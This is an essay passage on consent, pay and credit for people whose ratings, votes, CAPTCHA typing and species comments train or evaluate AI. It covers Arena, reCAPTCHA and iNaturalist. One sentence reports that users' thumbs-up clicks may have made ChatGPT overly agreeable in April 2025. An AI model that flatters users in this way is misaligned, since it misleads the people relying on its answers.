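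A reward model trained on preference judgements always replaces the raters who made them in a limited sense, because it takes over scoring they would otherwise do. One worker told the union about rating "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". Replacing raters in this way needn't be sinister, since the job would hardly exist without it, but a rater who expects steady work has good reason to want to know about it.

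Even fully informed people can each agree to work that leaves them all worse off. Suppose each of a thousand advisers can earn $6,000 for 40 hours on such a project at $150 an hour. The finished system will cost each of them $20,000 in lost fees, and one person's refusal won't stop it. An adviser who refuses loses $20,000, while one who accepts loses only $14,000, so each does better to accept, even though none of them would lose anything if they all refused.

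Nobody in this example has deceived or threatened the advisers, and each adviser consents for a sensible reason. They still sell their expertise for less than it costs them, because each can bargain only over her own hours. A union or professional body could ask for a share of the later profits, or for a notice period before the system goes on sale. It is hard to say whether the advisers are entitled to such terms, since customers might gain from cheaper advice and nobody has a right to keep their customers forever.

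Replacing workers with AI also affects people who never agreed to anything. A Mercor worker in California told the union that their project trained a model to make hiring decisions in place of recruiters. The project doesn't use the recruiters, so it can't use them merely as a means, but it may leave them worse off. That weakens the better-than-nothing defence of low pay, which assumes that the deal between company and worker harms nobody else.

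### If every platform doubled its rates

If every platform doubled its rates, the terms would become fairer for most people, and some complaints would disappear. The American on $15 an hour would get $30 and might no longer need public assistance. A labeller on a few dollars a day would still be poor, and her employer might still be able to pay far more.

Some evidence suggests that low-paid raters could earn more without losing their work. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, some people who rated Google's search results earned as little as $10 an hour until 2023, when they won a rise to $14. Contractors were still hiring for that job two years later. But higher pay may put some raters out of work. Kirn Gill, who rated search results in Missouri for $14 an hour, expected to be let go when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

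Higher pay would not resolve complaints about what raters know and what they can refuse, and a company could deal with those complaints without raising anyone's pay. If rates doubled, an Appen worker still would not know that her client was a military unit, Katya would still have only 45 minutes to think about a contract, and a rater still would not have agreed to have her screen tracked.

Payment offers some evidence about whether a company would have gone ahead without a rater's agreement. When the company hires her, it has to make an offer she will accept, because it can't get judgements from someone who turns the job down. When it later finds a new use for judgements she has already supplied, it doesn't have to make her another offer.

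Different raters therefore have different complaints. A lawyer with a successful practice who earns $300 an hour has little reason to call the pay exploitative, and she can leave a project she dislikes. If she has been wronged, it is probably because someone hid what the work was for. A labeller who earns a few cents a task may know what she is helping to build and still have a strong complaint about the pay.

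## Unpaid raters and volunteers whose contributions train AI

People who rate AI models without pay, or whose hobbies happen to produce data for AI, are more like the citizen-science volunteers who mark craters than any paid rater is. Nobody can answer their complaints by pointing to their wages. They may get free use of a chatbot, their names on a list or the pleasure of helping, and whether that is enough depends a good deal on what they thought they were helping with.

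### Voting for the better answer

The public comparison site Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors learn which two models they were comparing only after they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company uses the Bradley–Terry formula to combine the votes into scores for whole models instead of single answers.

Visitors to Arena had voted more than 10 million times by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena's revenue of $100 million a year comes to about $10 for every vote cast by then. Customers are also paying for detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users, so $10 isn't the price of a vote, but paid preference judgements can cost as little as a dollar. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at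 $3.1 billion in October.

Voters get none of this in cash. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids them to accept payment for votes, though the aim is to stop people from rigging the rankings. Under the same terms, anyone who uses the site gives Arena a permanent and irrevocable licence to earn money from their "content". Arena and the companies whose models it hosts may also use that content to improve their products. The definition of content includes "information" and "data" but doesn't mention votes, so it's unclear whether votes are covered. In an older FAQ, the company, then called LMArena, said it shared "just the conversation and votes".

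The current FAQ clears up some of this vagueness. In it, Arena explains that it releases part of its voting data to researchers, shares conversations with companies working to improve their models, and supports itself by selling evaluations. Many paid raters learn far less about their clients. A voter who has read the FAQ and votes anyway seems to have consented, even by Kleingeld's standard. But the terms also bind people who only browse the site, and browsing doesn't show that they have understood the terms.

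Visitors who don't want to vote can use an Arena mode that has no voting, but Arena collects their questions in every mode. In the mode where visitors choose which two models to compare, their votes don't affect the public ranking, but Arena keeps them for research. These visitors might reasonably have thought they were helping to rank the models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, raises a more serious doubt about what voters knew. It reports that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site's visitors and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. The 83 models with openly available weights, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them, averaging about 0.36 per cent each.

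The study estimates that even limited additional data from Arena could raise a model's score by up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, though a typical gain would be smaller. It treats the gain as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned to do well on Arena without necessarily becoming better at anything else. People who thought they were helping the public to compare models were also helping a few large companies to climb the ranking.

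LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, disclosed the data sharing in a March 2024 policy, which offered companies early access to data to improve their models and promised to release the same data to the public later. LMArena has defended testing unreleased models by saying that it lets the community influence them, and has said that it evaluates all models the same way. That is a fair answer to the charge of rigged voting, but it doesn't address the complaint about who gets the data. Arena now tells visitors in its FAQ that models with codenames are unreleased and that companies test different numbers of versions.

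Someone who voted in 2023 was helping a university project, and nothing suggests that its researchers were already planning to sell evaluations. She resembles a seabird volunteer whose results another firm buys five years later. She might feel let down, but it is hard to show that the researchers used her merely as a means to a business they hadn't yet thought of. Someone who votes today, by contrast, can find out about the business before she starts. She also gets free answers from models that might otherwise cost her money, sometimes before their release, so she has little reason to complain about the terms either.

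### Typing one word

Some contributions are so small that people hardly notice making them. In August 2014 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano signed up for a Gmail account, and Google's reCAPTCHA program made her type two words. According to her lawsuit, Google used only the first word to check that she was human. The second came from a text that Google's software couldn't read, and Google showed it to one person after another until their answers agreed, much as Moon Mappers combines several volunteers' circles. Google used such transcriptions in Google Books and Google Maps, and in work for paying clients such as the New York Times. Rojas-Lozano argued that Google was extracting free labour from people without telling them.

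In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016), Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal magistrate judge in California, dismissed the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. Corley held that they would not, partly because Rojas-Lozano had never claimed she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose. She also held that Google's profit was not a loss to Rojas-Lozano, and that no reasonable consumer would expect to be paid for a few seconds of typing. In her view, any harm did not outweigh the benefits, which included a free Gmail account and improvements to Google's other free services. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, summarises her reasoning as the idea that users' actions sometimes subsidise the services they enjoy.

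The ruling seems right about pay. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the American survey of data workers, five seconds spent typing a word is worth about two cents. But 100 million people typing one word each would do nearly 139,000 hours of work, worth about $2.1 million. Corley weighed one person's few seconds against benefits that depended on many people's typing. Comparing everyone's time with everyone's benefit would have been fairer, though the result might still have favored Google, since so many people use its free services.

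It is also doubtful that Google gave Rojas-Lozano the Gmail account in return for the second word. The first word was enough to show that she was human, so Google could have given her the account without the second. Google could also have openly made the second word a condition of signing up, and few people would have objected to typing one more word. But it couldn't fairly require the word and give a false reason for it. In the prompt reproduced in the lawsuit, Google told users that typing the words was "necessary to prevent automated signups", which, according to Rojas-Lozano, was true of only one of them. Corley pointed out that Rojas-Lozano hadn't said whether this was the prompt she saw.

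Some uses of a person are too trivial to need permission, such as standing in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of your eyes. That may excuse a company for staying silent about a few seconds of typing. It doesn't excuse giving people a false reason, although a lie about two cents' worth of work is a very small wrong. Asking what Rojas-Lozano would have done if she had known, as Corley did, is a sensible way for a court to decide whether she lost anything. On Kleingeld's account, the answer can't establish consent, because people who would have agreed still haven't been asked. Google could have avoided the whole problem by adding a line such as "The second word helps us transcribe books."

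Clicking a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer takes even less effort, and it is optional, whereas Rojas-Lozano had to type both words to get her account. Users also aren't given a false reason to click. They expect the company to learn that they liked the answer, even if they don't think about how.

Rating a chatbot's reply may give the company more than an opinion, however. Anthropic may train on rated chats, so a person who spends an hour asking about an illness and then clicks a button to say thank you might be giving the company the whole conversation. That is a significant contribution, even though the click takes almost no effort. A company that wants to train on the conversation as well as the rating should say so beside the button, where users will see it before they decide whether to click.

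The clicks also stop being trivial once a company combines them. Together, users' clicks may have helped to make ChatGPT overly agreeable in April 2025, changing a product that a very large number of people used, though no single user could have caused the change or been blamed for it.

### Identifying species on iNaturalist

Volunteers have trained AI for years on iNaturalist, a nonprofit platform where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi, and other users help identify them. *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, an article in Scientific American, reports that the community has more than 3.7 million people, of whom some 430,000 identify species for others. Their work trains a model that suggests a name when someone uploads a photograph. According to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), the January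 2026 version covered 112,613 species and other groups. iNaturalist generally adds a species or group to the model once users have supplied around 100 photographs from 60 observations.

*If not them us*, a Knowing Machines essay critical of the big AI companies, presents iNaturalist as an AI success story from outside Silicon Valley, backed by a community of volunteers. The volunteers can see what the model is for, and in return they get a tool that helps them with their hobby.

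On 10 June 2025 iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build a generative AI tool. The tool would explain why iNaturalist's existing model had suggested a species and how to tell that species from similar ones, apparently drawing on comments that volunteers had written to help one another. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* describes the protest that followed. Many users objected to the energy and water that generative AI consumes. Others feared that it would make up identification advice, or that people would treat its answers as authoritative and value professional taxonomists less. Some said they would delete their accounts.

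Most of these objections concern how the work would be used, not whether anyone would be paid for it. People who love wildlife had a particular reason to object, because they thought the technology harmed the environment. Like the campaigner who finds that her seabird counts are helping a wind farm, they feared that their contributions would damage what they cared about.

A year earlier, iNaturalist's executive director, Scott Loarie, had already written in *Search iNaturalist photos with text* (loarie, 2024) that the organisation was interested in training models on users' images and remarks to explain its suggestions. One reply was "Exciting!" The second announcement may have gone so badly because Google was involved, or because many more people saw it. An organisation evidently can't assume that its volunteers know about a plan because it once mentioned the plan on a blog.

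Loarie apologised within days. In *What is this*, a post on iNaturalist's forum, he wrote that "we really screwed up the communication". He said Google would get nothing in return for the grant except "some of the glow" of supporting a good cause. iNaturalist only had to make a demonstration, and it would not add the tool to the site if the tool didn't help. He mentioned that a similar demonstration, made with a Microsoft grant, had never become part of the site. The organisation also promised not to give Google special access to users' data.

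iNaturalist built something much more limited than many people had feared. Staff first tried the method on their own comments, then asked a small group of experienced identifiers for permission to use theirs. The demonstration that iNaturalist (2025) released in December started with 1,269,580 comments by 28 of these volunteers and four staff members. The team discarded very short comments, comments on observations not identified to species level, and species with fewer than 50 comments or fewer than three commenters. That left 44,049 comments on 173 species. Google's Gemini model wrote summaries for 150 of those species, each with links to the comments it was based on. iNaturalist used an existing model and did not train a new one on the comments.

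The demonstration passes most tests of consent easily, because iNaturalist asked people about this particular use and didn't use anyone else's comments. It needed to ask only 32 contributors to collect a huge amount of text, because they had written nearly 40,000 comments each on average. A version that covered every species would need comments from many more users, some of whom may no longer read their messages.

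That prospect worried people who knew the demonstration was voluntary. One participant in the forum thread *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise* asked staff to promise that a larger project would also use only the comments of people who had agreed. Another user found it "violating" to sift through the community's passion with apparently no way to opt out. Others liked the summaries. A leading identifier of one group of flies thought they were more coherent and helpful than the original comments.

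Later in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise*, a user argued that everybody had already consented. The user said the site's terms are deliberately broad because no organisation can list every future use of what people write, and that anyone who dislikes a use should leave. That may be legally right, though the user admitted to not being a lawyer. But a broader permission shows less about which uses a person had in mind when giving it. iNaturalist didn't rely on its terms for the demonstration, which suggests it saw a difference between legal permission and consent to a particular use.

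The same user warned that people who delete their comments damage conversations that others rely on. This makes leaving hardest for the volunteers who care most about the community. An Arena voter can stop voting without hurting anyone, but an identifier who deletes years of advice takes it away from beginners as well as from Google's model.

### Craters with names for sale

The volunteers who wrote to CosmoQuest, ready to sue over the naming of their craters, were also objecting to a particular use of their contributions. They were alarmed by Uwingu, a project that sold the right to name craters on the Moon and Mars and spent part of the money on science and science education. The International Astronomical Union, which approves official names, doesn't recognise the names Uwingu sold.

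The volunteers' legal case would probably have been weak. Marking a crater doesn't give someone ownership of it, and Reiheld and Gay don't report that Uwingu used CosmoQuest's data. But the letters make sense as a complaint about purpose. The volunteers had given their time to map the Moon for science, and did not want their work to supply a business with something to sell. It evidently didn't reassure them that some of the proceeds would go to science.

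Reiheld and Gay call this evidence anecdotal and don't say how many people wrote, but they think the "vocal few" may speak for a larger number who feel that the work is partly theirs. The iNaturalist protest has a similar limitation, since people who are content with a plan have less reason to comment on it. The two episodes don't establish what most volunteers think, but they do show that some people who willingly contribute to one project will refuse another use of the same work, even one much like the first. On the accounts that require actual consent, it makes no difference if these people are a minority, because the majority can't consent for them.

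The 10 million votes on Arena don't show that the voters would accept anything a company might do with their votes. Some might be happy to improve a chatbot but not a system that picks military targets. Arena's licence covers "all legal purposes", which lets the company use the votes in ways that its voters have probably never considered.

### Credit and other returns

The table compares what contributors get instead of pay and how much influence they have.

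| Contributors | Credit | Other returns | Influence over the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | At most an anonymous identifier | Free use of models, a public ranking and some open data | Votes affect the ranking, not the company's business |
| Chatbot users who click thumbs-up | None | Perhaps a better chatbot | They can leave the button alone |
| reCAPTCHA users in the lawsuit | None | Access to a website and better free services | None over the second word |
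| iNaturalist identifiers | Their comments appear under their names on the site | Learning, company and a tool that suggests species | Public protest, and a choice about joining the demonstration |
| CosmoQuest crater-markers | A place in a long list of names | Learning and a part in new science | They can object or leave |

Reiheld and Gay want every volunteer to receive credit, but credit suits some contributions better than others. A comment explaining how to tell two beetles apart shows its author's expertise. A vote for one chatbot answer is one of millions, and listing the voter's name would tell readers almost nothing about what she did. She may also not want her name beside a question about her debts. Arena protects voters' privacy by removing identifying information before it shares their conversations, which also makes it harder to credit them. For citizen science, Reiheld and Gay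 sensibly suggest asking people separately whether they want to give a name for publication.

Credit can also be misleading when an AI model rewrites what somebody said. One identifier whose comments went into the iNaturalist demonstration said they mostly identify common garter snakes on the Californian coast, where the snakes nearly always have red heads. Snakes of the same species in the eastern United States look different. If a summary presented a red head as an identifying feature everywhere and linked to that person's comments, it would credit them with advice they never meant to give. Readers can check the original comments, but only by opening a menu, and one forum user predicted that most people wouldn't bother.

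Learning is a more valuable reward for many identifiers, and an AI tool may put it at risk. One volunteer wrote that they had learned a great deal from other people on the site, and that each claim that AI was better or faster made them less willing to identify anything. They feared they would end up correcting a program instead of talking to people. A staff member replied that human identifications would always matter, and hoped that showing the original comments would lead to more conversation. Another user said the summaries would make them more likely to write useful comments, because people would finally be able to find those comments.

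Both reactions are reasonable, and it is too early to know which will be more common. The worry is serious, though. If beginners stop asking people for help because a program answers first, the identifiers will lose the company that made the unpaid work worth doing, and iNaturalist can't replace that with a bigger grant or a longer list of names. Arena voters don't face this risk because they come to the site to talk to AI models.
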